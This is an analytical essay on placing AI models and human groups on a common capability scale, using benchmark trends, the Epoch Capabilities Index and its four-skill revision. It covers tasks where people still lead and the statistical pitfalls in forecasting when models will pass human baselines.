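Most tests have human baselines for only one or two skill levels, so few can show the whole climb on their own. GPQA has baselines for experts and educated outsiders but not for ordinary people, while the ARC tests mainly have baselines for ordinary people. Comparing the levels requires putting many tests on a common scale, as a capability index does.

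### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The log-odds of the score are therefore α(C − D). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

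WeirdML and ARC-AGI-1 both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI-1 (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI-1.

Turning the formula around gives a model's ability from its score s:

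C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α.

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML has an ability of 145.4 + 0.364/0.08, or about 150. One that scores 72% on ARC-AGI-1 has an ability of 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, also about 150. The index rates the two models as equal although they never took the same test.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates them together with the models' abilities. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

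### People as test-takers

Index values are meaningful only in comparison with one another, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human reference points by treating each group of people like a model and estimating its ability from published scores.

Suppose a group scores 70% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI-1. The WeirdML score alone implies an ability of about 156, and the ARC-AGI-1 score about 149. A least-squares fit, the kind Ho and colleagues used, puts the group at about 151. This is closer to the ARC-AGI-1 figure because that benchmark's curve is steeper, so the same error in ability causes a larger error in the predicted score.

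The lab's results use units like those of the original paper, on which GPT-5 scores 2.81.

| Human level | Ability | Distance from the level above it in this table | Crossing date | Tier gap | Pace, units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | – | December 2022 | – | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 0.99 | February 2024 | 14 months | 0.85 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 1.00 | May 2025 | 15 months | 0.80 |
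| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.99 | October 2027 (projected) | 29 months | 0.82 |

The last gap between tiers takes about twice as long to cross as the others because it is about twice as large on the scale, not because progress slows down. The whole climb from average person to top performer would take 58 months, close to Yudkowsky's estimate of about five years between the village idiot and Einstein.

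The steady pace is an assumption, however. The lab fitted a straight line to the abilities of the top three models at each date and read all four crossing dates from it, so the pace between levels has to be the same apart from rounding. Actual models can reach a level earlier or later than the line does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, matches the domain experts but came out in March 2025, two months before the line reaches their level. The line would pass a committee of domain experts, whose ability is 2.97, in about November 2025.

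The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for passing top performers, which makes the last gap 24 to 34 months. This interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how good top performers are. Their estimated level is based on two scores of 90%, the Olympiad medallist's on 20 MATH problems and the best player's on GeoBench, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's o1 had already beaten the medallist's score in 2024, so GeoBench probably accounts for most of the top performers' large lead over GPT-5, and the projected date for passing them on technical tests depends heavily on it.

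### Has the climb become faster?

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 points a year among reasoning models. The table shows some of the models that set records.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
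| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. In September 2024, their trend line started 4.7 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace.

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months, and 14 points a year means one every 4.3 months.

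An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. Its 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Its pace before April 2024 is higher than the newer analysis found, partly because it starts in December 2021. It therefore includes the period between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, when the best models gained about 7 points, which the newer analysis leaves out. The earlier analysis also requires the two trend lines to meet, so it can't distinguish a sudden jump from faster growth.

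Ho and colleagues found a similar change in spring 2024, with the pace rising 1.95-fold. But their method also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated datasets that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger evidence because it tested how well different trend lines predicted later results. Three of its four measures showed a clear acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index.

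The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained models for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

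If the pace did double in spring 2024, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's estimates of the time between tiers are misleading. The lab estimates that models took 14 months to climb from average person to skilled generalist and 15 months from skilled generalist to domain expert. The two climbs cover the same distance, so the first should have taken about twice as long as the second. The lab's estimates are nearly equal because it used a single straight line, which can't show an acceleration. The first climb probably took more than 14 months and the second less than 15, although the lab's choice of benchmarks could also have changed the trend.

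### Are the distances real?

The explanation that top performers are "twice as far away" assumes that a point of ability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. An August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that it doesn't. The index works like an IQ scale, on which the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because the test's designers defined the units that way.

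The index measures ability in units defined by an S-curve, so a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95% on the same test. If the curve instead followed a normal distribution, the second gain would be about a fifth smaller than the first. According to the essay, this is a minor problem because other reasonable curves would leave the broad picture much the same.

The larger problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements would produce large rises in scores, and progress could look steady. Using the index to distinguish this from truly steady progress requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which real benchmarks fit to varying degrees. The essay suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the index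 and METR's time horizon could partly come from a shared flaw in measurement.

This criticism mainly affects the acceleration, the doubled distance to top performers and the projection for October 2027, which all depend on the spacing of the scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale moves people and models together, so it doesn't change which of them is ahead on a given date. The past crossing dates and the months between them can therefore be right even if the distances are wrong.

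### Why one scale failed

The lab had to exclude eight of the 38 benchmarks from its main analysis, including ARC-AGI-1 and SimpleBench, because they are easy for people and hard for AI. When it included them, the average person appeared more able than the domain expert.

The index estimates a benchmark's difficulty mostly from how models perform on it. Average people did well on puzzles that defeated most models, so their estimated ability was very high. They had no scores on the hardest science tests to lower that estimate, and experts had few scores on the puzzles to raise theirs. The lab tried assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% on any test where average people scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above the average person, but the average person's estimated ability was still too high.

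The index puts the date when models passed average people at December 2022, but it leaves out puzzles, which makes average people look easier to pass. Models passed average people two years after that date on the first ARC test and three years after it on the second. The December 2022 date therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests.

Changing the units can't solve this problem, because the formula predicts that a test-taker with higher ability will score higher on every benchmark. It can't describe a person who beats a model on puzzles but loses to it on science questions. Models differ from one another in this way too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

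### Four skills instead of one

The lab's revision of September 2026 gives each test-taker four skills, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark a weight for each skill, a₁ to a₄. The expected score is then

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

where g is the score from random guessing and d is the difficulty.

Suppose a person has a puzzle skill of 2 and a science skill of −1, while a model has a puzzle skill of −1 and a science skill of 2. On a puzzle test with a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, where puzzle skill has a weight of 1 and all other skills have a weight of 0, the person should score 88% and the model 27%. On an equivalent science test, the two scores should swap.

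The lab named each skill after the benchmarks that depended most on it, rather than choosing the skills in advance. The results below are for the best models at the end of August 2026.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Position of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Long computer tasks ("agentic capabilities") | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Near skilled generalists |
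| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown |

People appear to lead on the older tests, but only because nobody has run most of them on recent models.

The time between tiers also differs by skill. If recent trends continue, models will take about ten months to go from matching skilled generalists to matching a committee of domain experts on long computer tasks, reaching the committee's level by mid-2027. On puzzles, they will match domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, a little over a year later.

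These results rest on very little data. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, and the average test-taker has about six. Many combinations of skills and weights can explain so few scores equally well, and the lab's repeated runs at first produced two different sets of skills. It therefore added two assumptions:

- A higher human level is at least as good as a lower one on every skill, where the ranking is clear. For example, a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist.
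- Each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, with a larger expected gain after a longer wait. The data can override this assumption.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills. The revised model also predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

The puzzle result depends heavily on the first assumption, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists. The lab's human data include no domain expert's score on either ARC test, so the experts' lead over models on puzzles comes largely from this assumption and the skilled generalists' score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The assumption is plausible, but a chemist's training may not help with coloured grids, and nobody has measured whether experts do better on them. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

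Four of the ten runs found the same skills as the other six but placed people differently. In those four, people are estimated to be much weaker at long computer tasks, so models are about to pass every human level there, but stronger at puzzles, where the best models are still below the average person. Both solutions fit the data equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't make the majority solution 60% likely, because a run can settle on one solution and never reach the other.

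On puzzles, direct comparisons favour the claim that models outperform most people, since models had already passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 by a wide margin. There are too few human scores on long computer tasks to settle the question there.

The revision also places every model since 2023 above all the human levels on scientific knowledge. That timing can't be right for expert-level science, because no model passed the experts on GPQA Diamond until September 2024. The lab suggests that this skill mostly reflects how widely a test-taker can recall facts across a field. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, chemists with PhDs scored only 43%, compared with 81% for the best model. The revision is probably right that models are ahead on such tests today, but they passed the experts much later than it indicates.

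### Does "expert level" mean expert?

A reader of the lab's first post objected that models clearly haven't passed average people, generalists or experts, because all three are still employable. The reader thought the results show that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and that the names of the human levels obscure this.

The lab replied that its results apply to closed-ended technical tests and don't mean that models can replace experts at work. But experts who took these tests in limited time scored lower than the leading models, and the lab considers "expert level" a fair description of that result.

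The reply is right about the test scores, and people still having jobs doesn't refute it. But the objection to the labels is also sound, and the lab's own revision supports it. The first version labelled the estimated 89.8% on MMLU a domain expert's score, and the second labelled it a top high-school student's. The revision also relabelled the Olympiad medallist from top performer to domain expert. Neither score changed, so a reader who knows only the label can't tell what level of performance a model has passed.

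Results from real work also support the objection. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 report that tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index. One organisation's standard may not apply elsewhere. Still, they fell short 20 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched the lab's "domain expert" level, and by September 2026 the best model was already about 21 points above it on the index.

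## Where do people still lead, and why?

Epoch AI compared six models with a standard for employees, not with measured human results. A few tests from 2025 and 2026 allow a more direct comparison, and people led on them in the latest published scores.

### Pictures and freelance projects

Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, and its partner Elorian run Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive reasoning about images and videos. When it came out in October 2026, 20 people set a baseline of 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. By 22 October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 55.4%. That score predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may now be smaller than 38 points.

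Twenty people are enough to establish a lead this large. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the lower end of the 95% interval for the human average would be about 86%, still 30 points above the model. The choice of questions could matter more than the number of people. If the organisers dropped questions that people found confusing, the human score would be too high, as it is on GPQA Diamond, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

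The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay. Agents get the brief and the files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. A year later, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, or 51 projects, with GPT-6 Astra one project behind.

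People score 100% on this index only because their own work is the reference. A second freelancer given the same brief would often do worse. If two equally good professionals each did every project, and evaluators always preferred one version, each would win about half the time. Human parity is therefore probably nearer 50% than 100%. The best agent still scores far below that, and its standard error of 2.6 points is too small to explain the gap.

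### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by METR's Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The same article reports that recent models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if work can meet METR's bar without its staff finding it useful.

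The bar also appears to be a standard that METR chose, not the score of a measured group. To get a human baseline, researchers could write designs under the same time limit, and colleagues could score the human and model designs without knowing which were which.

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested had solved. But the model showed weak judgment on a more open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR (2026) found its successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

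In the other November task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the LMCA dataset, which METR (2026) lists among its five test tasks for Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, a collection of 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and correctness, and gave it an overall rating.

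One argument is supposed to derive a moral duty from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her beliefs about duties are true as well. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

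The main score is a loss that increases when a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order. Each wrongly ordered pair adds the difference between the two critiques' human ratings, and Cooper and colleagues divide the total by the number of pairs. For example, if the human ratings of three critiques are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a model that swaps the last two has a loss of 0.3/3, or 0.1.

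| Judge | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

Compared with random ratings, GPT-4o reduced the loss by about a sixth, and GPT-5, a year later, reduced it by a little over half. These models are too old to show how large the gap is today, but their progress suggests that models get better at judging arguments as their other abilities improve.

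Six people contributed ratings, but the table compares models only with those of Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model whose views were sound but differed from Cooper's would lose marks. A human baseline on this measure would show how closely other people agree with Cooper. The other raters discussed their largest disagreements with one another, so they may agree more closely than outside philosophers would.

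The dataset also favours the models because they could score well partly by recognising the writing style. About half of the critiques are model-written, and those are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

### When the human baseline moves

A forecasting contest can't reuse its questions for long, because the answers become known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet. Forecasters give each event a probability p, and their Brier score for that question is

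(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If people answer new questions in every round, their score can change even when their skill doesn't. Suppose superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) score 0.08 in an easy round and 0.14 in a hard one, where lower is better. A model that enters only the hard round and scores 0.12 beats the superforecasters on the same questions, but looks worse than them if compared with their easy-round score. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty to make rounds comparable.

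In October 2025, superforecasters had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). A forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer and right 91% of the time would score about 0.081, and if both figures were 89%, the score would be about 0.10. The institute's trend line showed models matching superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, so the 2025 result is too old to show whether superforecasters are still ahead.

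If superforecasters consult the latest models, their scores may also rise with each release, as with any AI-assisted baseline.

Competition records only improve, so a model can beat one month's record and trail the next month's without getting worse. One such competition is the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR uses a constrained version of it, and Mythos 5.2's strong result there was one of the main reasons METR viewed the model favourably on checkable tasks. Records also stop being human baselines once competitors use AI to set them.

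### Can a computer check the answer?

Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. This works best when a computer can grade the attempts. Expert grading is much slower. Graders on GDPval needed more than an hour per comparison, so a million comparisons would take about 500 years of full-time work.

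Human grades are also less reliable. A grader who is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% gives a signal only 60% as strong as a perfect grader's, so averaging out the errors takes roughly 2.8 times as many attempts (1/0.6²).

This explanation fits METR's judgment tasks and the freelance projects. Cooper and colleagues found more support for it by comparing ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning improved the ratings in six pairs, worsened them in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were small. Their best guess is that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy. On TasteVal, too, hiding the score after each experiment halved one model's efficiency, although on only four tasks.

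Scores within software engineering show a similar pattern. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks from public projects. The best score is only 59% for restructuring code without changing what it does, and 67% for writing good tests. Whether code is well structured is harder to check automatically than whether it works. But the leaderboards list no human scores for these benchmarks, so people might do no better.

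GDPval is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because its tasks have no answer key and models still passed professionals on them within three months of its publication. The lack of an answer key may still slow progress.

Some tasks with checkable answers also remain hard for models. *ENIGMAEVAL* collects 1,184 puzzles with unambiguous solutions and reports that they typically take teams of skilled solvers hours to days. Solvers have to find connections between seemingly unrelated pieces of information. Epoch AI says frontier models score near zero on the hard set, which comes from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt, though newer models may do better.

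OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven at the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). Programmers can test much of that code by running it, so a lack of automatic checks is unlikely to be the main problem.

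### Do models see and know enough?

Weak perception is a natural explanation for people's lead on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Models appear weaker with speech than with text. On Scale Labs' tests of long conversations, the best model scores 82% in writing and 60% with spoken input, although the two tests may also differ in difficulty. Sharper screenshots alone improved one model's score on OSWorld.

A model that scores poorly on pictures may identify every object in a photograph but fail to infer what is about to happen. Researchers could test this by giving models an accurate written description of each image. If scores rose to near 93%, perception would be the main problem, and if they stayed near 55%, inference would be. The descriptions would have to leave out the conclusion, which is difficult for a writer who sees it immediately.

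Poor perception may also explain some of the models' failures on freelance projects that involve video or design, but it can't explain the results on the philosophy task, which is all text.

Missing context better explains why people still lead at designing METR's evaluations. METR's researchers know what they have already tried and what they need next, and much of that knowledge is hard to fit into a prompt. Newsroom America reports a related finding from OpenAI that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and more checkable. Naam attributes the gap between internal task lengths and METR's time horizons to the messiness of real work.

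Agents struggle here partly because they don't ask for missing information. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether they notice gaps in their instructions and ask useful questions. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 80% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, so even a model that leads on many other tests often fails to get the information it needs.

Context can't explain every case where people still lead, since judging a critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs requires only two short passages. It also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of complex inference coding tasks, since both kinds of work happen inside the same company. The coding tasks may be longer or depend on more of the company's software.

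### Tests chosen because models fail

Researchers usually want a new benchmark to be hard for current models, and this can make people appear to lead when they don't. Suppose a person and a model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If researchers keep only the 200 questions that the model got wrong, the model scores 0% on them and the person scores about 80%, although the two did equally well on the full set.

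A second model with the same ability but different weaknesses would also score about 80% on those questions. AI would then appear to jump from zero to human level in one release, without any improvement in ability. Real models share many weaknesses, so the jump would usually be smaller.

This kind of selection affects part of Cooper and colleagues' dataset. They generated many critiques with language models and added some on which their best AI judges disagreed. Selection explains less about puzzle hunts, whose writers set out to challenge people, and about the Remote Labor Index, whose projects come from paid work. Still, any list of tests on which people lead is selective, because tests drop off it once models overtake people.

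All four explanations fit the hard puzzles worst. The puzzles' answers are easy to check, the necessary clues are in the puzzle, and their writers weren't trying to defeat AI. Poor perception may contribute when a puzzle contains pictures. The label "lateral thinking" describes the remaining weakness but doesn't explain why systems that prove famous conjectures would have it. OpenAI's inference coding tasks are the other poor fit, unless they turn out to need much more context than the training-run checks.

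*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested hypotheses about what causes this unevenness against METR's records of models attempting tasks, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mainly to the limits of the data and method, but also became more doubtful that a few simple, measurable properties can describe where models are strong.

### How much does an unpassed baseline show?

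Humanity's Sixth Sense was about two months old in early December 2026. Models took nine months to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-2, so a human lead on a two-month-old test is very weak evidence of a lasting limit in models.

A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new test depends on something AI won't be able to do for decades. Suppose also that models pass half of all other tests within nine months, half of the remainder in the next nine, and so on. If models still haven't passed the test after t months, the chance that it marks a lasting limit is

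0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−t/9)).

| Months without a pass | Chance of a lasting limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 14 | 25% |
| 36 | 64% |
| 61 | 92% |

The Remote Labor Index is about 14 months old, but the table's 25% is too high for it because the calculation doesn't account for scores on the index. The best agent's score rose more than eightfold in the first year. It would have stayed flat if there were a fixed limit near zero.

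Even the 92% would have been misleading for ARC-AGI-1, where crowd workers stayed ahead for 61 months, until reasoning models arrived. The formula assumes that the chance of a pass is the same every month, which is wrong when progress depends on a new method. Several years of poor scores may show only that researchers haven't found that method yet.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes METR's evidence of rapid surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose even faster, from 0.5% to 79% in about eight months. A low score is therefore weak evidence that models will take long to pass a test.

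Evidence of a lasting limit on what models can do would be much stronger if scores on some tasks stayed flat for several generations while models improved at other tasks and developers trained them for these. The tasks would need to be new and chosen without regard to which ones models fail. Models would also need adequate tools, memory and budgets, since a poor test setup can look like a lack of ability. An explanation of the limit would be more convincing if it predicted which new tests models would fail, instead of accounting for failures afterwards.

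None of the cases here meets that standard. On evaluation design, METR's ratings of models rose from clearly below its bar to slightly above it in a year, rather than staying flat. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify, so it may take years to learn whether people's lead in judgment is shrinking as quickly as their lead elsewhere did.

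## What does the pace imply for forecasts of AI capability?

When scores show a trend, forecasters can extend it to estimate when models will outperform people. A common method is to convert each record score to log-odds, fit a straight line to the results over time, and find the date when the line meets the human baseline.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose people score 70% on a new test, and the best model score rises as follows.

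| Months after publication | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −1.99 |
| 3 | 17% | −1.59 |
| 6 | 21% | −1.32 |
| 9 | 32% | −0.75 |
| 12 | 38% | −0.49 |
| 15 | 47% | −0.12 |

The best-fitting line is

log-odds = −1.99 + 0.126 × months.

A score of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which the line reaches after (0.85 + 1.99)/0.126, or about 22.5 months, seven and a half months after the latest score. A line through the raw percentages would reach 70% almost three months later than the log-odds line does, because scores rise slowly at the bottom of the scale and the line would project that slower pace into the future.

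Both the line and the baseline have errors. The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation *s* of about 0.07. At the crossing month *t*\*, the line's standard error is

s × √(1/n + (t\* − m)² / Σ(t − m)²),

where *n* is the number of scores, *t* the month of each and *m* the average month. The second term grows with distance from the data, so long extrapolations are much less certain than short ones. Here the standard error is 0.09, and dividing it by the slope gives 0.7 months.

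If the human score has a standard error of 5 points, its log-odds have a standard error of 0.05/(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.24, which is equivalent to 1.9 months of progress. The combined standard error is √(0.7² + 1.9²), or about 2.0 months. With only six scores, the 95% interval runs from about month 18 to month 27. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human baseline, so testing more people would improve this forecast more than waiting for another model.

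A different baseline moves the date too.

| Human baseline | Crossing, months after publication |
|---|---|
| 60% | 19.0 |
| 70% | 22.5 |
| 80% | 26.8 |
| 90% | 33.2 |

Raising the human baseline from 70% to 80% delays the date when models pass it by about four months, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds more than six months. Differences of this size are common. For example, the two expert baselines on GPQA Diamond are 11.5 points apart.

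The calculation also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If a tenth of the questions are faulty and nobody can score above 90%, refitting moves the 80% crossing from month 27 to month 30. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, faced this problem with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks whose highest possible score is unknown. They fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 2.0 to predict when models would reach 1.5, and found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by around half a year.

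A change of pace matters more than any of these errors. If the pace doubled after month 15, the remaining wait for the 70% baseline would shrink from 7.5 months to under four. If it halved, the wait would be 15 months, well outside the 95% interval.

### Why a list of passed baselines looks too fast

A forecaster might ask how long models took to pass people on earlier tests, rather than fit a trend. The answer will be too short if it includes only tests where models have already passed people.

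In an invented set of ten tests, models passed six after 6, 9, 10, 15, 20 and 30 months. They haven't passed the other four, which came out 4, 12, 24 and 36 months ago. The median of the six known times is 12.5 months, but it leaves out the four unpassed tests (censored observations), three of which have already lasted 12 months or more.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, counts each unpassed test for as long as it has existed. When models pass one of the n tests still under observation, the estimated share of tests not yet passed falls by 1/n of its current value.

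| Month of a pass | Tests still under observation | Share not yet passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 89% |
| 9 | 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 7 | 67% |
| 15 | 5 | 53% |
| 20 | 4 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 20% |

At month 15, for instance, five tests remain under observation and models pass one of them, so the share of tests not yet passed falls by a fifth, from 67% to 53%. The share drops below half at month 20, which makes the median time to parity 20 months instead of 12.5. The chance of a pass within a year is 33%, compared with 50% based on the six known cases alone.

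This estimate is right only if the unpassed tests are no harder than other tests of the same age. A test that models have not passed after three years is probably harder than most, so a single average describes neither the harder tests nor the easier ones well.

People also tend to cite the most striking cases. The three fastest passes in the example average about eight months, so citing only those would make progress look more than twice as fast as it does by the Kaplan–Meier median.

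Test designers also influence the interval, because they usually pick tasks just beyond current models. At the pace in the first example, models would need 24 months to climb from 10% to a 70% baseline, but only 13 or 14 months from 30%. Choosing easier questions therefore shortens the time to parity. Such a record also provides little evidence about tasks far beyond current models, which rarely become benchmarks because every model would score zero.

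Another selection effect works the other way, because designers often discard tasks that models can already do. Many skills on which models passed people quickly therefore never appear in the record. Mercor's accounting tasks are an exception, since a model had passed the accountants 15 months before the benchmark existed.

### Which way forecasters missed

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU for the middle of 2022. On MATH, where the record was 6.9%, they expected about 13%, and the best model got 50%. In log-odds, the actual gain was nearly four times what they expected. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got 67.5%.

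Some forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low, and others were too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews predictions, including those of LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most members, but still underestimated it on two tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, check AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that they helped write in April 2025. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was too high, as was the average forecast in the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey.

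| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI 2025 survey) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

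Forecasts were far too cautious on MATH and FrontierMath, where models started with low scores. They were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified, where models had already reached 72% when AI 2027 came out. Forecasters who think in percentage points would make these errors, because a steady gain in log-odds raises scores a lot in the middle of the scale but only a little near the top. Todd admits to a version of this mistake, having failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is like one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 18.5%. But these are only a few cases, and flawed questions could also have held back scores on SWE-bench Verified.

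Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026. The AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, about 28 years before the survey's median. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

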